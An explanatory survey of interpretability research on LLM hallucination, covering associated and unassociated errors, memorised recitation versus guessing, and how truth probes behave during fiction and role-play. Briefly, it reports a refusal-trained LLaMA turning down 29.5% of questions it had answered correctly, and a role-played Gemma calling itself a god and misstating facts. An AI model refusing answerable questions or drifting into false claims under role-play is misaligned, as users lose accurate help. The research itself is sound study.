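Given "Marie Curie, born in 1867, discovered", Phi-2 continued with "the elements polonium and radium". Given "Helena Brandström, born in 1871, discovered", it continued with "a new species of moth". Both continuations are specific and fluent, but at layer 28 the difference gave words such as "Radiation" and "radioactive" on Curie's side and only fragments such as "Brand" on Brandström's. The names' different lengths could affect the comparison, so Tuomi repeated it with an invented name that had the same number of tokens as Curie's and got a similar result.

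In one case, Phi-2 was almost as certain of an invented mountain's height as of a real one's. Tuomi asked it for the heights of Mount Cook in New Zealand and an invented Mount Silverhorn, describing both in the same words. Phi-2 gave the correct 3,724 metres for Mount Cook and about 2,800 metres for Silverhorn. The entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is higher when the model is less certain, was 2.14 for Cook and 2.36 for Silverhorn. The difference in activations gave "volcano" and "climbers" for Cook, and "1100", "1200" and "1300" for Silverhorn.

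Tuomi picked these pairs by hand and didn't intervene on them, so they can't show that the retrieved facts caused the correct answers. The method can also miss information that is present but aligns only weakly with any single word. The individual words aren't very meaningful either. Five small networks that differed only in their random starting weights made the same distinctions but had almost entirely different words at the top of their lists.

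### False answers about familiar subjects

So far, the comparison has mostly been between correct answers about familiar subjects and invented answers about unfamiliar ones. But a model can also say something false about a familiar person. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama. He was born in Honolulu, but his name appears so often alongside Chicago that a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago".

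On the three-step account, the early layers would fill the activation at "Obama" with associated words, very likely including both cities. The relation would arrive at the last position as a request for a city, and the upper heads would extract the city with the strongest link to Obama. If the prompt were "Barack Obama taught law in the city of", the same steps would give "Chicago" again, and the answer would be true. (Cheang and colleagues' own example of a true sentence says that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught there and studied elsewhere, so it is an error of just this kind.)

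They call this kind of false answer an associated hallucination. In their other example, a model that has no relevant information about Brenda Johnston completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". This is an unassociated hallucination, because the model would be about as likely to say Portland for many other names.

To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens, much as Geva and colleagues had done, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For probabilities P before the blocking and Q after it, with H for entropy as before, it is

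JS(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and it can be at most one bit. Suppose only two answers are possible and blocking "Obama" lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1. The divergence is then 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If blocking "Brenda Johnston" lowers the probability of "Portland" from 0.6 to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.007 bits.

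Cheang and colleagues labelled a false answer as associated if its divergence was above the average for all the correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. They called all correct answers factual associations, whatever their divergence.

The experiment asked for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, in prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The birthplace examples are only illustrations. Of 12,293 answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated hallucinations. The counts for Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, were similar.

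Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but they were more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least viewed group, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most viewed group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. People who ask mainly about famous people would therefore see a larger share of associated errors than people who test a model on obscure names.

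Inside LLaMA, associated errors looked much like correct answers. The activations at the subject's tokens were about as large, and about as much information flowed from them to the last position. In unassociated errors, the subject's activations were about 5% smaller in the middle layers, and less information flowed from them. At layer 25, the last-position activations for different unassociated errors still resembled each other, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 (1 means two activations point in the same direction). The average was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors. This is probably because information about each subject had pushed these activations apart, while those for unassociated errors still mainly reflected the wording of the prompt.

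Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various signals separate false answers from correct ones. For each kind of error, they trained classifiers on 1,000 false and 1,000 correct answers and tested them on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activation | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
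| Probe on the last position's activation | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Each signal worked well for unassociated errors and poorly for associated ones. Generating five answers to each prompt and checking whether they agreed also worked better for unassociated errors (AUROC 0.84) than for associated ones (0.62), because a model that reliably links Obama to Chicago will keep answering Chicago.

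In a final experiment, the researchers tried to train LLaMA to refuse instead of giving false answers. They trained one version to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those where it would have made an unassociated error, 28% of those where it would have made an associated error, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to refuse when it would have made an associated error than when it would have been right. Another version, trained to refuse on associated errors, refused only 33% of new questions that would have led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that would have led to unassociated ones.

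### Stored associations and truth

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations and are a poor guide to whether its answer is true. The results from Gemma and Claude fit this. A feature for familiar names should be active for Obama whether the model gives his birthplace correctly as Honolulu or wrongly as Chicago.

Weak reliance on the subject is a good reason to doubt a model's answer, but strong reliance is much less of a reason to trust it. Even if a perfect detector removed all 7,381 unassociated errors from LLaMA's answers, 1,406 of the remaining 4,912 answers, or about 29%, would still be false.

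A single overall score can hide this problem. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones would have an overall AUROC of about 0.89 on LLaMA's mix of errors, because most of them are unassociated. Ferrando and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.73 for a feature that responds to uncertainty in a small Gemma chat model, but they don't separate the two kinds of error. How well correctness probes in general perform may also depend on which errors the test set contains. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting results for the two kinds separately.

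The table also helps show how much activations add. For unassociated errors, the best probe reached 0.93, but page views alone reached 0.87 without any access to the model. Someone who recognises from the prompt that the subject is obscure already has much of that information. For associated errors, a reader who knows that Obama was born in Honolulu can immediately spot the mistake if the model says Chicago, though another language model might have learned the same misleading association.

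### How firm is the conclusion?

Part of Cheang and colleagues' result follows from how they labelled the errors. They defined associated errors as those that depend strongly on attention to the subject, so blocking this attention naturally affects those errors more. The researchers acknowledge this and point to other interventions as independent support, in which they corrupted the activations at the subject's tokens or at the last position. But information can get from the subject to the last position only through attention, so corrupting the subject's activations partly tests the same dependence again.

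The poor detection of associated errors is harder to explain this way. The labels make associated errors and correct answers depend on the subject to a similar degree, which removes one clue for a probe. But the activations might still contain other traces of truth, and the probes should have found any that were strong and easy to read. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.69, clearly better than chance, so it did find something. These probes used particular layers and fairly few examples, so another method might find more.

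A second problem is that blocking attention to a name measures how much the answer depends on the name, and that dependence can exist even if the model has stored nothing about the person. Asked for someone's father, a model could make up a first name and copy the surname. Blocking attention to the person's name would then change the answer a lot, and Cheang and colleagues would label the error as associated. They excluded some relations that a model could guess from the form of a name, such as citizenship, but parents' names seem guessable in the same way.

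Some of the correct answers may also be lucky guesses, since the researchers checked only whether they were true. The average is a somewhat arbitrary threshold. Many correct answers probably fall below it, so a false answer labelled "unassociated" might still draw on the subject about as much as some correct ones do. A lower threshold would move errors from the unassociated group to the associated one and could change the detection scores for both.

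The experiments also cover a narrow range of cases. Cheang and colleagues tested two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on short prompts that ask for one fact. Both were base models, so they had not been trained, as assistants are, on when to refuse. The researchers did not study long answers, models that reason before answering, or models asked to state their own confidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only commercial model discussed here, and the work on it consists of detailed case studies without comparable error counts.

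Larger models could differ in either direction. They probably store more facts about more people, so they would more often answer "Honolulu" instead of "Chicago" when the prompt asks for a birthplace. But more training also creates more associations with obscure people, so some answers that a small model makes up with almost no associations to draw on might become associated errors in a large one.

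## How does reciting memorised text differ from guessing by surface patterns?

A model described as "quoting what it learned" may be doing one of three things. Suppose its training data includes a biography with the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in November 1867, the youngest of five children." A model that prints this sentence word for word is reciting. A model that writes "Curie came from Warsaw" is stating a stored fact in new words. A model that has stored nothing about a woman called Zofia Kowalczyk, but writes that she is from Poland because her name looks Polish, is guessing from a cue, though the guess may well be right.

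*FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes memorising a text's wording (verbatim memorisation) from memorising the facts it states (factual memorisation). *SoK* (2023), an overview of memorisation, points out that a model that has memorised a text stating a fact has also stored the fact, but in a low-level form. Such a model might recite a biography that says Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and still fail when asked which famous chemist came from Warsaw.

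### Finding memorised passages

The usual test for memorisation needs only text. A researcher gives the model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls a passage that passes this test discoverably memorised. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, on 13,450 passages of 100 tokens from the Pile, the public dataset it was trained on. Given the first 50 tokens, the model reproduced the other 50 exactly for 442 passages. For 12,422 passages, it made its first mistake within about ten tokens.

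Large models can recite long passages of memorised text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that four commercial models of 2025 reproduced parts of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. The longest unbroken stretch was 821 words for GPT-4.1 and 9,070 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers could check the output against the book, and a 9,070-word match is too long to be plausibly explained by lucky guessing.

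A model might guess 50 tokens correctly without having memorised them. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models also trained on the Pile. About 6% of the passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter version seemed to have memorised were very rare in its training data. The researchers read these and found that 54% followed a template whose variable parts were already in the prompt, 17% continued a pattern such as a numbered list, 21% were variants of other texts, and 8% combined common phrases. A version of the model saved before training reached the passage could sometimes already produce it.

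In a controlled test, the researchers then trained two copies of the same saved model on almost the same data, but showed only one copy a set of new passages. In the 160-million-parameter version, the copy that had never seen the passages still predicted about 25% of the memorised tokens correctly. So even a recitation from memory includes some words the model could have guessed. Repetition also mattered. After a single exposure, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of a new passage, or about 5 if the researchers had shuffled its words.

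### Signs of recitation inside the model

Stoehr and colleagues looked mainly at gradients, which measure how much the model's prediction error would change if a weight or an activation changed slightly. For memorised passages, the weights in the lower layers had a larger share of the gradient than they did for other text. One attention head in a low layer stood out. At the first generated token, it attended mostly to rare words in the prompt, such as "Subscribe" and "Washington", and its attention correlated at −0.97 with how common a token was. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words to identify it and look it up.

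That head may have more to do with predictable text than with recitation. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, found that 54% of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were computer code, where strict syntax limits what can come next. Dentan and colleagues trained classifiers to label passages as not memorised, guessed or recalled. The classifiers used the attention weights that three Pythia models, with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, computed anew for each passage. A passage counted as guessed if the model reproduced it exactly but most of its second half was predictable from the first. All other memorised passages counted as recalled.

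The classifiers had an F1 score of at least 89% on every class, where F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found. An earlier division into four classes reached only 64.7%. Attention in the lower layers was most useful for identifying guesses, and attention in the last layers for identifying recall.

Dentan and colleagues separated guesses from recall using rules about the text, including how much wording its two halves share. Anyone with the passage could apply those rules without looking inside the model. Attention weights seem more useful for distinguishing recalled passages from text the model hasn't memorised, because a reader would otherwise need the original.

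Output probabilities may give much of the same information. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, compared the scores of the two most likely next tokens. In Pythia-2.8B the average gap was 2.0 for ordinary text and 8.8 for memorised text. After the softmax, a gap of 2.0 makes the top token about 7 times as likely as the second, and a gap of 8.8 makes it over 6,000 times as likely. Attention heads also put more than 95% of their weight on a single token 1.4 times as often in memorised text as in ordinary text. But the two sets of text weren't matched for predictability, so predictable text that the model had never seen, such as a standard legal notice, might show the same signs.

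Huang and colleagues tested which words of a recitation depended on the prompt. They replaced the activation at one prompt token with one from unrelated text and checked whether the model still produced the memorised word. Some words changed, while others depended on the words just before them, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one. No single activation in the prompt determined the whole passage.

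Huang and colleagues also copied activations from the model that had seen a passage into the one that hadn't. This could make the second model produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the second model used its own attention or MLP weights for that layer. They conclude that a model stores information about some of the words and fills in the rest with its ordinary ability to predict language.

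Starting a recitation seems to require something more than continuing one. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) shortened the prompts for 4,047 memorised Wikipedia passages until GPT-Neo 125M departed from the original wording. They then looked for the connections inside the model that determined whether it kept to the wording at that point. Connections that could start a recitation could also continue one, but some could only continue it. In both cases, they needed at most 5% of the model's connections to reproduce most of the effect.

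### Passages and facts in the weights

Another approach is to edit a model's stored weights and see which abilities get worse. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the model's error in predicting text rises when the weights shift in a given direction.

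Suppose shifting a model's weights in one direction raises the loss by 1 on each of 10,000 texts, for an average rise of 1. If shifting them in another direction raises the loss by 50 on a single memorised passage and doesn't change it on the other texts, the average rise is only 0.005. Directions that affect only one passage are therefore steep for that passage but nearly flat on average. Merullo and colleagues sorted directions in the MLP weights of three layers by average curvature and removed the flattest.

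Before the edit, the model recited 99.9% of a set of memorised passages exactly, and afterwards 3.4%. Other abilities survived to different degrees:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Recalling a fact therefore seems to use some of the same machinery as reciting, but much less of it. Accuracy fell more for rarer facts. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive, one of the rarest kinds of fact in the test, but barely changed for naming a country's largest city.

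The flat directions don't only store memories, though. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Comparing scores before and after an edit also doesn't show whether the model recited any particular answer.

Activations gave a related but smaller signal. At one layer, activations along the flattest half of the directions were on average 23% stronger for memorised text than for other text. This average doesn't show how reliably anyone could classify a single passage.

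### Right answers that are guesses

Astrid Lindgren, the children's author, was born in Sweden. A model that says so may have stored her birthplace, or it may have gone by her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a way to separate such cases. They sorted completions from GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models into four categories:

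- Generic language modelling: the prompt doesn't call for a fact, and the model simply continues the text.
- Guesswork: the model names the right kind of thing, such as a city, but changes its answer when the researchers reword the prompt.
- Heuristics recall: the answer stays the same across rewordings, but comes from a cue. The cue may be the person's name, or the prompt itself, if "was born in" makes the model favour London for everyone.
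- Exact fact recall: the answer is stable and correct, the subject is well known, and the researchers' filters find no such cue.

An answer counted as stable only if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings. For heuristics recall, the researchers used invented names, since a model can't have stored facts about people who don't exist.

Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset often used to study recall. GPT-2 XL completes all of these prompts correctly, but the researchers judged that 510 of its answers (42%) probably relied on a heuristic, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. Geva and colleagues took their prompts from the same dataset, so some of the correct answers behind the three-step account were probably guesses.

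The researchers then used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It first corrupts the activations for the subject's name, which makes the original answer less likely, and then restores one activation at a time. If p is the probability of the answer, the share that an activation recovers is

(p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_original − p_corrupted)

If corrupting "Astrid Lindgren" lowers the probability of "Sweden" from 0.6 to 0.1, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.35, then restoring that activation recovers half of the lost probability.

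For exact fact recall, the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name had the largest effect, which fits the idea that they retrieve stored facts. For guesswork and generic text, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered more. Heuristics recall had no clear peak. Blocking attention to the name lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. It made little difference for heuristics, but that group includes answers prompted by the wording alone, which wouldn't depend on the name.

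Mixing the categories hid these differences. Saynova and colleagues averaged 330 cases of exact recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork, and the result looked like exact recall even though two thirds of the cases were not. A peak in such an average therefore can't show that any particular correct answer came from a stored fact.

A small network given the causal tracing results for a single prompt picked the right category 72% to 78% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. But it may partly have learned to recognise familiar names, because the heuristics group consists of invented people, while exact recall required both a well-known subject and a correct answer. Saynova and colleagues also made their categories using only rewordings, page views and simple checks on names and prompts, so someone who can rerun the model can do the same without reading its activations.

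### Searching the training data

If a model's training data is public, a reader can search it for the model's answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes searches that found test questions in the training data of open models. For code, *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing* (2026) describes a method that moves a window along the generated program and counts the pieces that also occur in the training data.

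A long match between a model's output and its training data is good evidence of recitation, unless the text was predictable anyway. A match on a single fact is much weaker evidence. A search for Astrid Lindgren would turn up many pages that give her birthplace, but the model could still have guessed it from her name. Finding nothing can be more informative. If no document mentions Teodor Brankwell, the invented chemist, the model can't have recalled where he was born. But a search for exact wording misses translations and alternative spellings, so it can find nothing even when a relevant document exists.

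Most models don't allow such a search. Dentan and colleagues chose Pythia because the full training data isn't available even for most open models, and this is one reason why so much research on recitation uses small or old ones. With a closed model, a reader can still compare the output with a known book, or hide one option of a published multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Leading commercial models fill in the missing option far more often than chance would allow, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*

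Other tests use output probabilities, which some services provide. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) divides the probability of a continuation s after its original opening p by its average probability after many other openings:

P(s | p) / P(s)

This helps exclude stock phrases such as "all rights reserved", which are likely after many openings. It wouldn't exclude a numbered list, because "41, 42, 43" is very likely after "38, 39, 40" and unlikely almost everywhere else.

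The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a test that only requires changing the prompt. The test relies on memorised content being more sensitive to small changes than generalised knowledge. Evidence from GPT-Neo is mixed. Stoehr and colleagues found one passage where replacing the word "email" made the model go wrong 45 tokens earlier. On average, however, changing a word disrupted memorised passages less than other text, so a continuation that survives rewording could still be a recitation.

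## How does a model represent a request for fiction?

Neither "Ilse Marrant was born in Trieste" nor "Teodor Brankwell was born in Leeds" is true, since neither chemist existed. The sentence about Brankwell is an error because it answers a factual question, and the user will probably believe it. The sentence about Marrant is the opening line of a story the user asked for, so it doesn't mislead them.

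Some definitions of hallucination account for this difference. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into 11 types and defines fabrication as unverifiable content with no basis in real-world knowledge, "excluding artistic or creative fiction". Its standards also depend on the task, so a long answer to a factual question has to be accurate, but a story only has to be coherent. The same sentence can therefore count as a hallucination when the user asked a factual question but not when the user asked for a story.

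Fiction also has facts of its own. *About the Unreal* (2025) points out that we can judge whether Superman is strong only relative to some fiction. A model that writes "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is probably recalling Tolkien's novel much as it recalls Curie's birthplace. But no earlier text gives Marrant's birthplace, so the model has to make one up.

If activations distinguish a story from a made-up answer, the difference could appear at the end of the prompt, where the model has just read the request. It could also appear in the invented sentence, especially at the position where the model picks "Trieste".

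### Is inventing on request the same tendency?

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, used only text to test the view that stories and made-up answers come from the same tendency, so that an imaginative model is bound to be unreliable. They gave 79 models the same 80 tasks, which included solving a practical problem with a fixed set of tools and writing a story around a sheet of facts. Each response got one score for imagination, which rewarded novelty only where the prompt allowed it, and another for unsupported content.

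Of the 80 tasks, 55 had enough variation in the scores to calculate a correlation. The correlation was negative in all 55, with a median of −0.63, so models that invented well within the prompt's limits tended to add less unsupported content. The scoring could explain part of this pattern, because content that breaks the limits can lower the imagination score and raise the hallucination score. The researchers adjusted for measurements that the scores share and for general ability. Of 189 correlations between particular kinds of imagination and hallucination, 23 passed these checks, and 22 of those were negative.

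Tang and colleagues call imagination the "antidote" to hallucination, but their evidence is a correlation across models, which can't establish that. A well-trained model could be good at stories and careful with facts, and still use the same process to invent a city in a story as in a factual answer. *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) reports the opposite, that creativity always comes with hallucination. But it checks responses for factual accuracy and diversity before counting them as creative, so its creative responses aren't fiction.

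### At the end of the request

Activations at the end of a prompt seem to reflect what kind of prompt it is. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) recorded these activations for 61 prompts and sorted them into five clusters. One cluster contained only factual prompts, and another contained 12 of the 13 false-premise prompts whose answers could go either way. A probe on these activations was meant to predict how each prompt's answers would turn out, but within a single type of prompt its predictions were weak or no better than chance. The probe had apparently learned mostly to recognise the type, which a person can usually see by reading the prompt. The activations very likely distinguish a request for a story from other types of prompt too.

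A forum post from 2026, *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, compares internal measurements with a reading of the text. Its author prompted Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, to write in five modes. A text-only judge, Claude Opus 4.6, then tried to identify the mode:

| Mode | Correctly identified from the text |
|---|---|
| Analytical | 100% |
| Creative | 100% |
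| Emotional | 60% |
| Confident | 33% |
| Uncertain | 7% |

The judge mistook 14 of the 15 uncertain texts and 10 of the 15 confident ones for analytical writing. A classifier trained on internal measurements separated confident from uncertain texts with 76.7% accuracy. It relied almost entirely on the entropy of the next-token probabilities and the probability of the top token.

The creative mode was obvious from the text, and the internal measurements helped identify two modes that were hard to detect from the text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, which had to choose among five labels while the classifier chose between two. If the 76.7% comes from 30 texts, as the judge's counts suggest, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 59% and 88%. The signal also came from output probabilities, so an observer might not need activations to find it. The post describes the modes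 as epistemic states, so "creative" may not have meant a story with invented people.

A commenter objected that a classifier trained on two kinds of prompt will naturally learn to tell them apart. The author's later runs partly answer this. In one test, the system prompt specified Socratic questioning, but the user asked for plain exposition and the model wrote it. The classifier couldn't distinguish these texts from ordinary exposition, so it seems to have detected what the model was doing rather than the instruction the model had dropped. The last run added a simple text classifier based on word counts, which overall came within two percentage points of the internal measurements. One author did all this work with one small model and few samples, and nobody seems to have replicated it.

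### After a story, and during role-play

The direction a linear probe uses to separate true statements from false ones is often called a truth direction. A probe that tracked real-world truth in every setting would score a story's invented claims as false. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that such representations depend heavily on the setting.

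They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through space, and supplied both possible answers in turn. A probe learned to predict from the activation at "Yes" or "No" whether that answer was correct. With φ for the probe's score, they summarised the results as a margin, summed over the questions q:

margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

If the right answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are reversed, it adds −5, and the probe rates the wrong answer as the true one.

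The first experiment used a prompt that announced it was opposite day and gave two examples of false answers, including the claim that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin turned negative. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which answer was true, since the two are the same in ordinary conversation. They therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to find something that stayed the same when the expected answers were reversed.

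The new probe still flipped during role-play. In one scripted conversation, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end, the margin for questions about chakras was negative, and the model's accuracy on them had dropped from 77.8% to 0%. In a conversation about whether the model is conscious, the margin for questions about its consciousness also turned negative, and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4%. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations. When two copies of a model argued about their own consciousness, the scores swung depending on which side the model was playing.

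Stories moved the margin far less than the conversations did. The researchers inserted an exchange in which a user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one, then asked questions about the story's subject. The margin hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a conscious language model also called Gemma.

This is probably the closest published evidence on a request for fiction, and it suggests that a model can keep the content of a clearly labelled story separate from its answers about the world. But the researchers took these measurements after the story had ended, when the user was asking ordinary questions again, so they don't show what happened along the truth direction while the model was processing an invented sentence. The researchers also used only two stories, both written by another model.

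### Playing a character

Role-play doesn't always move the truth direction this far. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical people and five general types of character from the past. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The statements Darwin would have believed included the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light.

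With a detailed prompt, the model identified itself as the character in every test. The truth probe's scores for the character's false beliefs were still close to its scores for the other false statements, though slightly higher for all 15 characters.

The researchers also trained versions of the model on 300 in-character answers for each person. This raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When the researchers made a trained model state one of these beliefs and then asked whether it was sure, it defended the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often backed down while staying in character.

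More intensive character training raised the scores by 0.12 and the share of beliefs defended to 62%. So a model can play a role with little change along the truth direction, but enough training can start to shift its scores.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the false statements a character would accept from those it would reject. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003, so a model could represent what Darwin would say separately from what is true. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Lu and others on an "assistant axis" as evidence that activations also reflect the persona a model has been prompted to play. Such persona directions might help to tell a narrator from an assistant, but they seem less useful for telling recalled answers from invented ones, because a model is playing the assistant both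 when it recalls Curie's birthplace and when it invents one for Brankwell.

Why did the truth direction flip for Gemma and barely move for Llama? The models differ, and so do the subjects, since chakras and machine consciousness are less settled than nineteenth-century physics. Gemma had also already argued for the false claims, at least according to the script, before the researchers tested it. They read its activations at an answer in its own turn, whereas the Llama experiment placed separate statements in the user's turn. (Moving them to the model's turn made little difference.)

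Alternatively, the Gemma probe may still have partly tracked which answer would fit the conversation, since training on opposite day rules out only that reversal. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flips as role-playing, not as a change in what the model knows, and the Llama results fit that interpretation.

### What truth probes make of fiction

A high score from a truth probe doesn't show that the model treats a statement as being about the real world. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of statement, including facts, definitions and claims about fictional worlds, such as Frodo's journey to Mordor. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, so a probe trained only on facts can often identify what is true in a novel. This doesn't help much with Marrant, because Trieste is neither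 right nor wrong until the model writes it.

The same probes failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. For this test, Ying and colleagues counted false statements as honest, because the user had asked for them. A probe that tracked only real-world truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked only the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the activations contained the information but the narrower probes had missed it.

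Whether a model already knows a piece of fiction also seems to matter. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared two kinds of statement in 21 open models. Some came from known fiction, such as one that puts the cartoon city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used names generated for the experiment, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The researchers retrained a truth probe with one of these groups labelled as true, then measured how many real facts it no longer accepted:

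retraction rate = real facts accepted before but not after / real facts accepted before

For statements about cities, the median rate stayed below 2% whichever group was relabelled. This isn't very surprising, since the real facts kept their correct labels during retraining.

The effect on the models' answers was much larger. When 100 of the statements preceded a question about a real city, the median retraction rate was 27% for known fiction and 51% to 53% for the generated names. Perhaps the models recognised Bikini Bottom as fictional and partly disregarded it, but the experiment doesn't show that.

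Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for more direct signs that a model registers a premise as false. They used the Jacobian lens, which converts a middle-layer activation into word scores with a fitted linear map, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up at each token of an answer. In an unmodified Qwen3-8B, these words came up far more when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none, although the answer went along with the fact. A version of the model that the researchers had trained to accept false facts had written the answer. In that version, the words came up no more for false facts than for true ones.

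The same tool could show whether words such as "fictional" come up while a model writes about Marrant. But the result for stories may not carry over to a false premise presented as fact.

### Three sentences compared

We can use the running example to list which signals should differ. "Shown" means researchers have measured the signal in at least one model, usually a small or medium-sized open one. "Partly shown" means the evidence is indirect or comes from a few cases.

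| Signal | Curie, recalled | Brankwell, made up | Marrant, story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of request, at the end of the prompt | Factual question (partly shown) | Factual question (partly shown) | Story (partly shown) |
| Familiarity of the name | High (shown) | Low (shown) | Low (conjectured) |
| Reliance on the name when choosing the city | Strong (shown) | Weak (shown) | Weak (conjectured) |
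| Default refusal | Suppressed (partly shown) | Triggered but overridden (partly shown) | Not triggered (conjectured) |
| Next-word probabilities | Concentrated (partly shown) | Often spread out (partly shown) | Spread out (conjectured) |
| Score on a truth probe | High (shown) | Lower (partly shown) | Unclear (conjectured) |

The familiarity row refers to the known-entity features found in Gemma. The Brankwell column describes an unassociated hallucination, but an associated one would look much more like the Curie column.

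If the table is right, a made-up answer and a story should look similar when the model picks the city, because in both cases it has little stored information to use apart from cues such as how the name sounds. The clearest differences should be in how the model represents the request and in whether anything pushes it towards refusing.

A model can also make up an answer while showing signs of recognising that its subject is unreal. *Shared Imagination* (2024) asked models questions about concepts that don't exist and gave them the option of saying so. The models chose that option much less often than they recognised the concepts as fictional when asked directly. A signal for "fictional" at Brankwell's name would therefore not prove that the model was treating its answer as a story.

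### A matched experiment

No published study seems to have compared recall, made-up answers and requested fiction using matched sentences. One design would take two groups of people, those whose birthplaces the model gives correctly however the question is worded, and those it knows nothing about. Each name would appear once in a factual question and once in a request for a story, which gives four conditions:

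| | Factual question | Story request |
|---|---|---|
| Known person | Recall | Recall inside fiction |
| Unknown person | Made-up answer | Requested invention |

Researchers could then use the same sentence, "Teodor Brankwell was born in Leeds", in both conditions of the bottom row and compare the activations at "in", where the model predicts the city. The top row would show whether a recall signal is still present when the fact appears in a story. Researchers would need to include both sentences the model wrote and sentences they supplied, in case the two differ.

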